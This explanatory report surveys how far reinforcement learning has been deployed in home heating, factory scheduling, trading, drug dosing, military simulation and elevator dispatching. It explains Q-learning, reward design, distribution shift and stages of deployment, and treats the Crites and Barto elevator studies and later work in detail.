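# Reinforcement learning in scheduling, trading, drug dosing and military simulation: what is deployed and what makes it safe

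## What is reinforcement learning, and what does it mean to deploy it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to choose actions by trying them and receiving a numerical score for the results. Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the right answer, but RL software has only the score, which may not reflect an action's value until many steps later. The method suits jobs that require the same kind of decision repeatedly as conditions change. For thirty years researchers have proposed it for running elevators and factories, placing stock orders, setting drug doses and fighting simulated battles. Some of these systems act on the world without a person approving each step, while others have only run inside a computer model.

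Developers of language models also use RL, but there the action is a piece of text, and the reward usually comes from human ratings or an automatic check of the answer. This report covers the older use, in which the action is a move in a running operation outside the software, such as an elevator's next stop, an order on an exchange or a drug dose.

### The parts of the system

Home heating illustrates reinforcement learning (RL) and its deployment. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month in which an RL controller ran the thermostat of an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana.

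The agent is the software that makes the choices. Once an hour it reads the state, the information it uses to choose: the indoor temperature and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine. It then takes an action, which is a new thermostat setting in steps of half a degree Celsius. The reward is a number the designers choose to represent what they want. In this house it took the form of a bill: $0.15 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, $0.80 per kilowatt of peak demand, and $3 for every hour spent one degree away from the temperature the occupants had asked for. Somebody had to set that last price by hand, using their judgement. At $3, one hour at one degree too cold is as bad as using 20 extra kilowatt-hours, which is between a fifth and a quarter of what the house used on a cold day.

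A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. It can be a table with a row for each situation, or a neural network where the situations are too many to list. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, and the usual measure of that is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps when γ = 0.9.

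An agent with γ = 0 would choose each setting based only on the coming hour, which is a mistake in heating. Letting the house cool overnight saves electricity. But when the occupants want 20 °C again at six in the morning, a sudden jump in the setting can turn on the electric backup heater, which uses much more power than the heat pump to produce the same heat. On one of the milder days, the Indiana controller raised the setting in two stages, and the backup heater stayed off.

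### One step of learning

Many RL methods work by estimating Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted as above, that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one such estimate after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and r is the reward that followed. The next state is s′, and "max" means the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update.

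A thermostat simpler than the one in Indiana might earn points for comfort and lose points for electricity. At six on a cold morning, its Q-value for "go straight to 20 °C" is 10. The agent tries it, the backup heater comes on, and the reward is −4. The best Q-value available in the next state is 8. With γ = 0.9, the estimate of the action's value based on this attempt, called the target, is −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2. The old Q-value is 6.8 above the target. With α = 0.1, the agent lowers the Q-value by a tenth of that difference, to 10 − 0.68 = 9.32.

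The step is deliberately small because one bad morning may be bad luck, such as a window left open, and a large α would let it wipe out much of what the agent had learned. A small correction can still change behaviour. If "go to 19 °C first" has a Q-value of 9.5, the update moves it from second choice to first. The 8 in the target is also an estimate, which the agent will revise in turn. Over many repetitions, these updates carry the cost of the backup heater at six back to the Q-values of the settings at five, then at four, and eventually at midnight.

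Q-learning is one of several reinforcement learning methods. The Indiana controller instead learned a simple physical model of the house and used it to plan 24 hours ahead.

### Exploration

Suppose the Q-value of "go to 19 °C first" had started at 2 when its true value was 12. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never try it, and so never learn that the estimate was too low. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best in order to learn what they do. Under the simplest rule, the agent picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. Each such choice gives up some expected reward now for information that may increase reward later, and the difficulty is deciding how much to give up.

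*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) describes the cost of samples in a simulator, a computer model of the real system, as "virtually nonexistent". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a heating policy on 200 simulated winters with a decision every half hour, which comes to more than a million decisions. The policy's mistakes in simulation affected no one, and the same training in the real house, near Madrid, would have taken 200 years.

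In drug dosing, each experiment is a dose that a patient receives. Gazi and colleagues point out that even mild interventions limit experimentation. A user may delete a health app after a few badly timed messages, which ends both the treatment and the learning. In a market, an exploratory order executes at a real price and can lose real money. A large order also changes the price at which the next one executes.

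Avoiding exploration can also cause problems. The Indiana controller always took the action that looked best under its current model, and the model drifted. Its estimate of how strongly the sun warms the house became negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the rooms. Mulayim and colleagues name the lack of informative data as one likely cause. The controller still saved energy, helped by the model's physical structure, which ruled out larger errors.

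### Where the experience comes from

An agent can gather its experience in a simulator, from records of past decisions, or on the live system.

An RL system can practise without limit in a simulator, if one exists. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many real systems have no simulator and that building one can be extremely difficult. For houses, the obstacle is cost, because a detailed model of each home takes skilled labour, and saving that labour was much of the reason for trying RL. Even a finished simulator only approximates the real system. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the difference the "reality gap".

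Learning from records, or offline RL, needs no simulator and puts nobody at risk during training, but the records contain only what people chose to do. *NeoRL* (2021) observes that operators of industrial plant mostly take conservative actions that follow inherited practice, so the data hold little about anything else. The Indiana controller had the same problem on a smaller scale. It began by imitating the existing thermostat from a month of data in November 2023, when the setting hardly moved, so the data gave little evidence of how fast the house warms and cools.

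Live learning provides evidence from the real system, at real prices and in real time, but faults can corrupt that evidence. Outages in the internet link or the sensors interrupted the Indiana trial five times, for about a week in total. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the software logs it as carried out, the agent learns from an event that did not happen. A controller that does not learn would lose only an hour of control to the same fault. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before learning from the record.

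Projects often combine these sources. For example, the Indiana controller learned first from records and then kept learning during live operation. The Madrid policy stopped learning after its training in simulation.

### Two ways to go wrong

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward as written and the result its designers wanted. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists poorly specified rewards among nine obstacles to practical use. An agent rewarded only for saving electricity, for example, will learn to turn the heating off. Real cases are usually less obvious. The occupants of the Indiana house reported discomfort three times during the month. On two of those occasions, the controller received the full reward for comfort because the house was at 18 °C, exactly the temperature they had asked for at that hour.

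The estimated energy saving in the same trial depended heavily on whether the analysis corrected for indoor temperature. After correction for the weather alone, the RL controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%). But it kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, against 19.9 °C under the constant setting. When Mulayim and colleagues also corrected for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%, so most of the larger figure seems to have come from keeping the house colder. Model predictive control, an established method that plans ahead using a model engineers have fitted beforehand, saved 18.1% after the weather correction and 11.3% after both corrections. Neither result was statistically significantly different from RL's.

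Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets in use. Something like this happened near Madrid, where a heating policy trained on simulated seasons that ended in March, but its trial ran into April. Sunshine pushed some rooms to the top of the comfort range or past it while the valves to their floor heating were already shut. Manjavacas and colleagues count heat from the sun among the main things their simulator failed to reproduce accurately. An overly warm room is a minor problem, but *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes more serious ones, including walking robots that often fail outside the simulator and traffic-light policies that can hardly cope with real traffic.

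A more accurate simulator reduces distribution shift but does not fix a badly written reward. An agent that is better at maximising such a reward may do more damage.

### Stages of deployment

Claims that an RL system "works" can rest on very different evidence, and it helps to grade systems by how much their choices affect.

The lowest level is the simulation result, where the policy has run only inside a computer model. Most research on home heating is at this level. Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues knew of just 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests in homes. A simulation result establishes that one policy beats another in the model. *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, 2025), for example, reports travel times about 10% shorter than under a rule-based controller, in a simulator built from one building's button presses.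 Such a result doesn't show that the model matches the building. Researchers can test that only partly in simulation, because they can try only the errors they think of. For example, Manjavacas and colleagues made the walls and windows of a simulated test house worse after training. Rooms strayed from the comfort range by about 0.1 °C on average in most versions and about 0.5 °C in the worst, and energy use rose in all of them.

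In shadow mode, the policy runs on live data, and the operators record its choices without acting on them. This helps them find faults in the connections, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong unit or a forecast that arrives late, as well as choices that no engineer would accept. It does not show what would have happened if the policy's choices had been carried out. If the policy would have chosen 18.5 °C and the old thermostat was set to 20 °C, the log contains only the temperatures that followed from the 20 °C setting. Off-policy evaluation, a family of statistical methods for judging a new policy from records made under a different one, can only estimate the missing outcome.

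In advisory use, the policy recommends an action and a person decides what to do. The decisions have real consequences, but the results depend on both the policy and the person. A good result may be due as much to a nurse who overrode the worst suggestions as to the software, and a bad one may come from staff who ignored sound advice. How often people depart from the recommendations therefore matters a good deal. If they never do, the policy is in effect making the decisions, and if they nearly always do, the trial has hardly tested the policy.

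Autonomous use means that the policy's choice takes effect without a person approving it. In the first form, the policy is frozen, so it no longer learns and runs exactly as engineers tested it. The Madrid policy went straight from the simulator to this stage, with no further tuning. From 24 March to 5 April 2026 it set the heating water temperature and the floor valves of an occupied house. The only breaches of the comfort range that its developers single out were brief peaks of less than 1 °C in a bathroom and dressing area. The trial shows how the policy performed in a real house, which a simulation cannot do, but only under the conditions of those thirteen days. In simulation, one bedroom had dropped as much as 2 °C below the comfort limit in the coldest months, and a spring trial could not show whether the real bedroom would do the same.

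A frozen policy also becomes outdated as the people and clinics it serves change. Gazi and colleagues mention an agent that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo with a frozen policy, but this was possible partly because the game stays the same from one race to the next. The developers of HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages walking, have deployed it four times, updating it as they went, for groups ranging from sedentary adults to people with high blood pressure or obesity.

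The last stage is autonomous use with continued learning. The Indiana controller revised itself every midnight, and more often on its first day, when it let the house get quite cold. It then gave more weight to comfort without an engineer stepping in, which a frozen policy could not have done. The drawback is that a test result applies only to the policy as it was on the day of the test, and most of this controller's parameters were still changing when the month ended. Evidence at this stage is therefore as much about the learning procedure and the safeguards around it as about any particular policy. The Indiana system had a hard limit, which is a rule outside the learned policy that blocks certain actions whatever their expected reward. It ruled out any setting below 17 °C. Many systems also have a fallback, a conventional controller or a person that takes over when someone switches the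 policy off. In clinical trials, according to Gazi and colleagues, investigators often have to fix the learning algorithm in advance, and changing it partway through would invalidate the results. The fixed algorithm can still update the policy during the trial.

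## How much of what has been proposed is in use?

Most published applications of RL have been tested only in simulation. The share tested outside it varies by sector, and surveys differ on what counts as a real test, so no single figure covers the whole field.

### What the surveys count

The clearest count is in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt, 2026), which reviewed 196 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2024 on factory tasks such as choosing which job a free machine should take next. About 87% tested their policy only in a simulator with invented data. About 10% used real industrial data in the simulator, and about 3% (roughly six papers) connected the policy to physical test equipment. None reported a policy running a live production system on its own for a sustained period.

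One paper built on data from the car industry reported 24.2% more throughput than conventional scheduling, but this was in simulation. Another paper, one of the few to reach physical equipment, reported total costs 5% below those of experienced planners' past decisions.

Research on heating and cooling has produced more field tests. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found 2,892 papers on the two methods, 4% of which described field demonstrations. For RL alone, it cites an older review by Wang and Hong, in which about 11% of 77 studies took place in real buildings. The two shares come from different samples, so they do not show a trend.

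Khabbazi and colleagues examined 104 papers on field tests and judged that 71% used test protocols that could give unreliable estimates of performance. Across the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, weighted by test length. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported installation and running costs or discussed related difficulties, so an owner can't tell from most of them whether the savings would pay for the controller.

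One common fault is to control a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) found that only 34 of 80 papers on commercial buildings controlled the whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly allowed for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms. If a controller saves energy by letting one room cool, the neighbouring rooms lose heat to it and need more heating. In a simulated five-day cold spell, the controlled quarter of a building cost $1.83 less to heat, an apparent saving of 18%. The other three quarters cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62, or about 1.5% of the building's bill.

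When energy prices change slowly and are the same in every room, the overestimate, as a fraction of the true saving, is

e = α₁₂ / α₁₀

α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbours, and α₁₀ measures the same between that room and the outdoors. In the example they are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so e is 2 and the reported saving is about three times the true one. If a room has no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and none of its apparent saving is real.

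Robotics has the best-documented commercial use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades studies from level 0, simulation only, through laboratory and field tests to level 5, a commercial product. Four-legged walking has reached level 5, and ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics all report using RL in their robots' control systems for jobs such as industrial inspection. Robots that work physically alongside people have had far fewer successes, and RL for city driving has not gone beyond simulators and tightly confined tests. This is partly because engineers can simulate a walking robot fairly well, but a realistic simulated person is much harder to build. Tang and colleagues chose to study successes, so their sample cannot show what share of robotics research reaches commercial use. They also relied on the results reported in each paper,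 which often came from a single trial.

Other surveys describe the proportion without giving a figure. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most studies of RL for connected devices, including those for traffic, railways and river flow, stop at simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same of the "overwhelming majority" of driving studies, but it covers work done in one simulator, which made that finding almost inevitable.

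*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) compares work in manufacturing, energy and robotics by objective, algorithm and outcome. Its comparison tables have no row for where a study took place. They list an energy saving of "up to 22%" without indicating whether it was achieved in a building or a simulator. Farooq and Iqbal also write that RL "is revolutionizing manufacturing", which is hard to reconcile with Mayerhoff and Schmidt's count.

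Finance is even harder to assess. In *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025) reviewed 167 articles, including 62 on algorithmic trading and 45 on portfolio management, and concluded that RL generally outperforms traditional methods. Because firms keep performance data confidential, they checked their findings on a synthetic dataset they had designed to reproduce patterns in the literature. The dataset was therefore almost certain to agree with their findings, so the check adds no evidence about real trading.

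*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) tests AI trading methods in general more directly. It compares backtests, which replay past prices, with paper trading, which uses live prices but no money, and with real trades. Methods that did well in backtests often lost their advantage on live prices. Paper trading results were closer than backtests to real-money results but did not match them, and the methods did not keep beating the market when they traded real money.

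### Uses outside the four main fields

Outside scheduling, trading, dosing and defence, people are most likely to encounter RL in consumer software. In a narrative review that does not count deployments, Gazi and colleagues name online advertising among RL's practical successes and discuss recommender systems, which choose the next item to show a user. Health apps such as HeartSteps use RL to time their prompts, and several have gone through clinical trials. Tutoring software can use it to adjust the difficulty of questions. Medical researchers use it within trials to assign more of the later participants to whichever treatment has done better so far, which Gazi and colleagues call a mature application. Home energy is at an earlier stage, with short trials like those in Indiana and near Madrid.

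### Nine obstacles, seven years on

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine reasons why RL was slow to move from research into practical use. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 still report nearly all of them.

Two obstacles to deployment concern data. An agent may have to learn from the fixed logs of the previous controller, and once running it must learn from few samples, because a single step lasts an hour on some systems and months on others. Gazi and colleagues list scarce interaction as the first of two recurring challenges, and *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Ajayi and Udekwe, 2025) notes that most algorithms need millions of interactions to reach a usable policy. Factories have logs, but Mayerhoff and Schmidt describe how ownership boundaries, security rules and the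 labour of cleaning the records keep researchers from using them.

A third obstacle is size. A data centre's cooling plant has many sensors and controls, and the agent must learn how they work together. The fourth is that the agent sees only part of a system that keeps changing, as when a pump wears out or residue builds up in a pipe. Gazi and colleagues' second challenge is a stronger version of this. Health technology and its users can change so much over a few years that engineers must redesign the learning algorithm rather than just train it further.

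The fifth problem is delay. A valve may respond late, or the result that matters may arrive long after the decision, as with a patient's heart health six months after a prompt to take a walk. One remedy is to reward an earlier result that researchers believe leads to the later one. This speeds up learning, but the reward is misspecified if the link is weaker than they thought.

The sixth obstacle, computing each action in time, has eased in at least one field, factory scheduling. Conventional search methods work out a new schedule from scratch after each disruption, whereas with a trained policy most of the computation happens in advance, during training. In one comparison that Mayerhoff and Schmidt cite, an RL system produced a factory plan in 84 seconds, while a conventional search method took three hours. Controlling physical equipment can still require an answer in under a second and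 sensor data that arrive on time.

The last three obstacles are about what people want from the system. Safety limits are hard to learn from logs because violations are rare, and operators often take the limits for granted and never write them down. Rewards usually have to balance several aims. Of the 93 multi-objective designs in Mayerhoff and Schmidt's review, 81% mainly used a weighted sum of the aims, as in Indiana, where an hour of discomfort was weighted at $3. Operators also want to know why a policy acts as it does. Farooq and Iqbal still list safety and interpretability among the main problems. Hoque and colleagues write that financial regulators expect firms to be able to explain and audit automated trading.

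A 2020 follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, built the nine obstacles into a set of simulated tasks on which anyone can test an algorithm. Such a benchmark cannot reproduce the difficulty of connecting an agent to the systems around it, which gets much more space in the recent surveys. A factory's order system, production software and machine controllers may each record the same event differently, and the next plant will have a different arrangement. Mayerhoff and Schmidt conclude that this engineering now limits industrial use more than the choice of algorithm does.

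### Why the counts mislead

The number of papers is a poor measure of use. A researcher can produce a simulation study with a computer and some months of work, while a company may run one policy on thousands of machines and publish nothing. The walking controller in a commercial robot runs on every unit sold, but a survey counts it at most once.

Firms have good reason to keep a working system secret, especially in trading, where rivals who learn a method can erode its profits. Surveys can also miss such systems because of their selection rules. Mayerhoff and Schmidt accepted only peer-reviewed papers with enough detail about implementation, and a manufacturer protecting a profitable scheduler would probably meet neither requirement. Their finding of no sustained live control therefore applies only to the literature up to 2024, and some factory may well have been running such a system without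 announcing it.

Selective publication biases the evidence in the other direction. Researchers choose which trials to write up, and a company that lost a week's output at a plant to a bad policy has little reason to publicize it. Journals also tend to prefer new methods that beat old ones. Published gains are therefore likely to be larger than a typical buyer would get, even if each paper reports its own trial honestly.

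Vendors can also describe a product as RL when it runs ordinary optimisation, in which engineers write down a model and a solver finds the best plan. The two look much alike from outside, since both choose actions that maximise a score. The difference is that RL learns its decision rule from rewards collected through experience, simulated or real, and sales material seldom gives enough detail to check this. How often vendors mislabel products this way is unknown.

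Companies do not usually announce that they have switched a system off. They may do so because the engineer who understood it has left, or because a retuned conventional controller does as well for less money. The paper that described the launch stays in the literature and later surveys go on counting it, although it is good evidence of deployment only for the period it covers.

The table below grades each of the four main fields by the furthest stage that any one system is publicly known to have reached, so a high grade does not mean wide use.

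| Field | Furthest stage publicly documented | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Autonomous use with continued learning in ride-hailing; tests on physical equipment in factories | Lyft's account of how it matches drivers with riders; for factories, the review by Mayerhoff and Schmidt |
| Trading | Autonomous use in carrying out clients' orders | Royal Bank of Canada's own description of its Aiden system |
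| Drug dosing | Advisory use in a small hospital trial | Insulin doses recommended under doctors' supervision |
| Military simulation | Simulation for war games; autonomous use in test flights for air combat | The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew with safety pilots aboard |

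## Why were elevators an early test, and did the method reach real buildings?

Elevator dispatching means deciding which car answers which call. It was among the first large practical problems on which researchers tried RL. In simulation, RL produced shorter average waits than every dispatcher they compared it with. Thirty years later, there seems to be no public record of an RL dispatcher in daily service in a building.

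### Why elevators

Robert Crites and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts did the best-known work on elevators, with money from the US Air Force. Barto (1996) conceded in the grant's final report, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, that elevators had no obvious relevance to an air force. They were a good test because dispatching resembles many other large scheduling problems, is far too big for standard methods, and divides naturally among several controllers, one for each car.

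A ten-storey building with four cars has 18 call buttons in the halls and 40 buttons inside the cars, and each car can be in about 18 combinations of floor and direction. The number of possible states is therefore

2¹⁸ × 2⁴⁰ × 18⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²²

before counting how long anyone has waited. Dynamic programming, the classical way to find the best policy, works through every state repeatedly, which Barto estimated would take thousands of years here. An RL agent in a simulator learns only from the states that come up as the cars run.

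Crites and Barto chose the evening rush because it involves the most decisions. In a pure morning rush, everyone boards at the lobby, the car has to stop wherever they ask, and then it returns empty, so the only real choice is when to close the lobby doors. In the evening, the choices include how high to send a car before it turns round and which floors it should stop at on the way down.

### Four agents with a shared penalty

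*Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Crites and Barto, 1996) describes a simulated building with ten floors and four elevator cars, each holding 20 people. A car took 1.45 seconds to pass a floor at full speed and 7.19 seconds to slow down, open and close its doors, and speed up again. During the simulated hour, between 1 and 18 people arrived at each upper floor every five minutes, nearly all of them going to the lobby.

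Each car had its own agent, trained by Q-learning. As the car approached a floor, the agent chose whether to stop there or continue. Crites and Barto used fixed rules to settle most other decisions. Two rules came from what passengers expect. A car could not pass a floor where someone inside wanted to get off, and it could not turn round until it had served everyone travelling in its current direction. Three more rules came from the designers' own knowledge. A car could not stop where nobody wanted to get on or off, it could not pick people up where another car had already stopped, and it had to go up when it could go either way. With these rules in place, the agents did not have to learn the obvious by trial and error.

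All four agents received the same penalty, based on the squared waiting times of everyone still waiting in the building. No agent knew what the others were about to do, so they could learn to cooperate only through this shared penalty. If one car skipped a floor and another picked up the passengers soon afterwards, the penalty stayed low for both. But each agent was also penalized for the other cars' mistakes, which made it harder to learn which of its own decisions were good.

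Because decisions came at irregular intervals, the discount on future costs depended on elapsed time. A cost t seconds in the future counted e^(−0.01t) times as much as an immediate one, or about 90% as much at ten seconds and 37% at 100. The Q-values estimated future costs, so the agent favoured the action with the lower Q-value.

A neural network stored the Q-values. It had 47 inputs, 20 hidden units (the units between input and output), and two outputs, one for stopping and one for continuing. Eighteen inputs described the hall buttons and how long ago they were pressed, 16 gave the car's own position and direction, and ten showed roughly where the other cars were. Two flagged the highest floor with someone waiting and the floor with the longest wait, and the last was a constant.

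Each system trained for 60,000 simulated hours, which took four days on a workstation of the time. *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Crites and Barto, 1998), a longer account of the work, also reports results from shorter training, in which the agents reduced their random exploration more quickly. The average wait was 19.3 seconds after 950 hours of training, compared with 14.7 seconds after 60,000.

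### How large was the advantage?

The table compares the separately trained agents with three of the conventional methods by average wait and by the share of passengers who waited more than a minute.

| Method | Down traffic only | With 2 upward passengers a minute from the lobby | With 4 upward passengers a minute from the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector method | 21.4 s; 1.12% | 27.3 s; 9.24% | 30.3 s; 13.50% |
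| Finite Intervisit Minimization | 16.0 s; 0.11% | 17.9 s; 0.50% | 20.8 s; 3.10% |
| Empty the System | 15.1 s; 0.25% | 18.0 s; 1.56% | 20.1 s; 3.12% |
| RL, one network per car | 14.7 s; 0.07% | 16.9 s; 1.40% | 18.8 s; 2.40% |

The sector method, which gives each car its own zone of the building, resembled what many real elevators used. With down traffic only, RL's average wait was almost a third shorter. Empty the System, which searches for the fastest way to clear everyone now waiting and assumes nobody else will arrive, came much closer to RL. But it used exact queue lengths, which ordinary call buttons cannot supply, and a version that estimated them had an average wait of 15.8 seconds. Both versions also needed so much computation that they would have been hard to run in real time. A simple rule that sends rising cars to the highest floor with people waiting was more practical, and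 its average wait was 16.8 seconds.

The 0.4-second lead over Empty the System is uncertain. Crites and Barto put the margin of error at ±0.13 seconds, but that covers variation between test hours, not between training runs. Barto's report to the Air Force gives 14.4 and 14.9 seconds for two RL systems with a different network layout, so changing the layout could shift the result by about as much as the lead. The advantage in total journey time was larger, at 41.7 seconds against 47.1, even though the penalty did not count time inside the car.

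The agents had trained only on downward traffic, and a fixed rule made rising cars stop for upward calls. Even so, their lead in average wait over the best rival grew to 1.0 second with two upward passengers a minute and 1.3 seconds with four. But at two a minute, 14 in every 1,000 passengers waited more than a minute under RL, against 5 in 1,000 under Finite Intervisit Minimization, a search method that also aims for low squared waits. At four a minute, RL was ahead again on this measure.

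### Why square the waiting time?

Suppose two passengers each wait 30 seconds. Their squared waits add up to 900 + 900 = 1,800. If one waits 5 seconds and the other 55, the total is 25 + 3,025 = 3,050. The average wait is 30 seconds in both cases, so only an agent that minimises squared waits, rather than the average, would favour the first.

Minimising the average wait can mean neglecting someone on a quiet floor. If skipping one passenger raised that person's wait from 20 seconds to 60 but cut the waits of 20 others from 20 seconds to 17, the total wait would fall by 20 seconds, so an agent rewarded on the average would skip the passenger. Penalising squared waits discourages this, because the skipped passenger would add 3,200 to the sum of squares and the others would reduce it by only 2,220.

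If the agent were scored only on the number of waits longer than a minute, it would neglect a different group of people, those who have already waited that long. Someone who has waited 61 seconds is already in the count, and waiting longer doesn't add to it. The agent would score better by leaving that person and collecting someone who has waited 55 seconds.

Even when waits are squared, the time a passenger spends stuck in a car that stops at every floor adds nothing to the penalty unless riding time is counted too. A real elevator also can't detect how many people are waiting, only how long ago the first of them pressed the button. Crites and Barto tested a version that estimated later arrivals from the timing of button presses, and it did almost as well as one that used every passenger's true wait (15.3 seconds against 15.2). To keep learning stable, they capped the estimate at 0.04 arrivals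 per second on each floor, but the simulated rate reached 0.06 in the busiest five minutes, when the estimate would undercount the people waiting.

### Amsterdam, thirty years on

Later researchers had better algorithms and more data, but they still worked in simulation. Crites and Barto had suggested giving the agents information about the type of traffic, and Wan, Lee and Shin (2024), in *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*, centred their design on awareness of traffic patterns.

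Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet simulated a building at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam with six elevators and 15 floors. In the simulation, reinforcement learning cut travel times by about 10%, or two seconds per passenger. They reconstructed trips from button presses recorded in June 2023. The records did not show how many people each press represented, so the researchers drew group sizes from a statistical distribution based on other buildings. The rule-based method they used for comparison, which is still common in ThyssenKrupp elevators, picks the car that adds the least total travel time for new and existing passengers.

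The agent made a decision only when someone pressed a hall button, and it could send up to three cars. Much of its advantage seems to come from being able to send more than one. A version limited to one car did only slightly better than the rule-based method, which also sends one. A version that could send two cars reduced waiting times but used more energy. A fair test of the learning itself would also let the rule-based method send a second car.

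One design made a separate yes-or-no decision for each elevator on every call. Sometimes it chose no for all six, so no elevator came. The agent lost 100 points each time, as much as for one passenger waiting 1,000 seconds, but it still did not learn to avoid the mistake. Its average waiting time was close to that of the better design, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. The better design chose from a list of 41 combinations of one, two or three elevators, so it always sent at least one.

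The Amsterdam reward also gave long waits no extra penalty, as squaring the waiting times would have done. It subtracted 0.1 points for each second that each passenger spent waiting or riding. Apart from discounting, waits of 5 and 55 seconds therefore reduced the reward by the same amount as two waits of 30 seconds.

### Has a manufacturer installed one?

The closest documented work by a manufacturer involves the Japanese firm Fujitec. Markon, Kita and Nishikawa (1994), in *Adaptive Optimal Elevator Group Control by Use of Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to imitate an existing controller, then improved it with a simple form of RL. Crites and Barto identify that controller as a Fujitec product. In a simulation with six cars and 15 floors, they report, the network cut the average wait by about one second in a typical building and almost four in a busier, less typical one. Starting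 from a working controller avoids the poor service of early training, but it may keep the policy close to the old one. Markon and colleagues judged the method feasible for industry based on simulation tests.

Bartz-Beielstein, Preuss and Markon describe Fujitec's later neural controller in *Validation and Optimization of an Elevator Simulation Model with Modern Search Heuristics*. They tuned 36 of its settings with an evolution strategy, a search that varies the settings at random, scores each version in a simulator and keeps the best. This trains a controller, but it isn't evidence that an RL dispatcher is in service.

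Several elevator products have names or descriptions that could suggest RL. Hitachi's *昇降機* (2014), a summary of its elevator products, describes a dispatcher called FIBEE that learns each day how people use the building, forecasts demand and uses the forecast to assign cars. The Asia Business Daily's *HDC Hyundai Development Company Signs Agreement with HDC Labs and Hyundai Elevator* reports that Hyundai Elevator and two partners are developing an "AI elevator", but the image analysis it describes is for measuring crowding in the cars, not for learning where to send them.

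Public sources therefore describe RL dispatchers only in simulators, and the adaptive dispatchers they describe in products are of other kinds. An unannounced RL installation could still exist. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues note that dispatching rules are usually trade secrets, and Crites and Barto complained that published descriptions were vague because manufacturers wrote them as marketing. Patents or technical papers from large firms such as KONE and Otis might also describe systems that their product pages leave out.

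### Why conventional dispatchers persist

The manufacturers' reasons are not public, but the research shows several obstacles. One is that conventional systems already adapt. In *知能群管理エレベーターシステムの開発* (1983), Hitachi described a dispatcher that uses built-in simulations to help adjust its settings to changing traffic. Hitachi reported 10% shorter average waits and 30% fewer long waits than with its previous system. An RL product would have to improve on decades of such tuning, and beating a basic sector method is little evidence that it could.

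Another obstacle is the range of conditions a controller must handle. Crites and Barto wrote that a real installation would need training for morning and between-floor traffic. It would also need new actions, such as parking idle cars and holding the doors at the lobby. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet add that their system would need separate rules for fires and out-of-service elevators. An owner willing to accept longer waits to save more energy would have to retrain the agent with new reward weights.

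Crites and Barto's method also fit poorly with the custom in Japan, where, according to them, elevators traditionally show waiting passengers which car will come as soon as they press the button. Their agents decided at each floor whether to stop, so it was not certain which car would answer a call until that car began to slow down. Destination control, in which passengers enter their floor in the lobby, raises the same difficulty. According to *Reducing Energy Consumption by an Optimization Algorithm in Elevator Group Control*, such a system normally assigns a car at once, whereas a conventional one can usually change the assignment later. Destination control also gives the dispatcher passengers' destinations, which removes some of the uncertainty that made RL attractive.

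### What a bad dispatcher can do

A dispatcher has little direct control over the machinery. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues describe a group controller that decides which floors the cars should visit, while a separate controller for each elevator operates the doors and measures the load. Another separate system, the safety chain, protects against dangerous movement. It is a circuit that includes door locks and limit switches and stops the motor if any contact opens. Mitsubishi Electric's *ビルシステム*, a summary of its building products, lists a device that guards against a hydraulic elevator moving with its doors open. The device uses the emergency gear that already stops a car descending too fast, and it is a separate product from the company's dispatching system.

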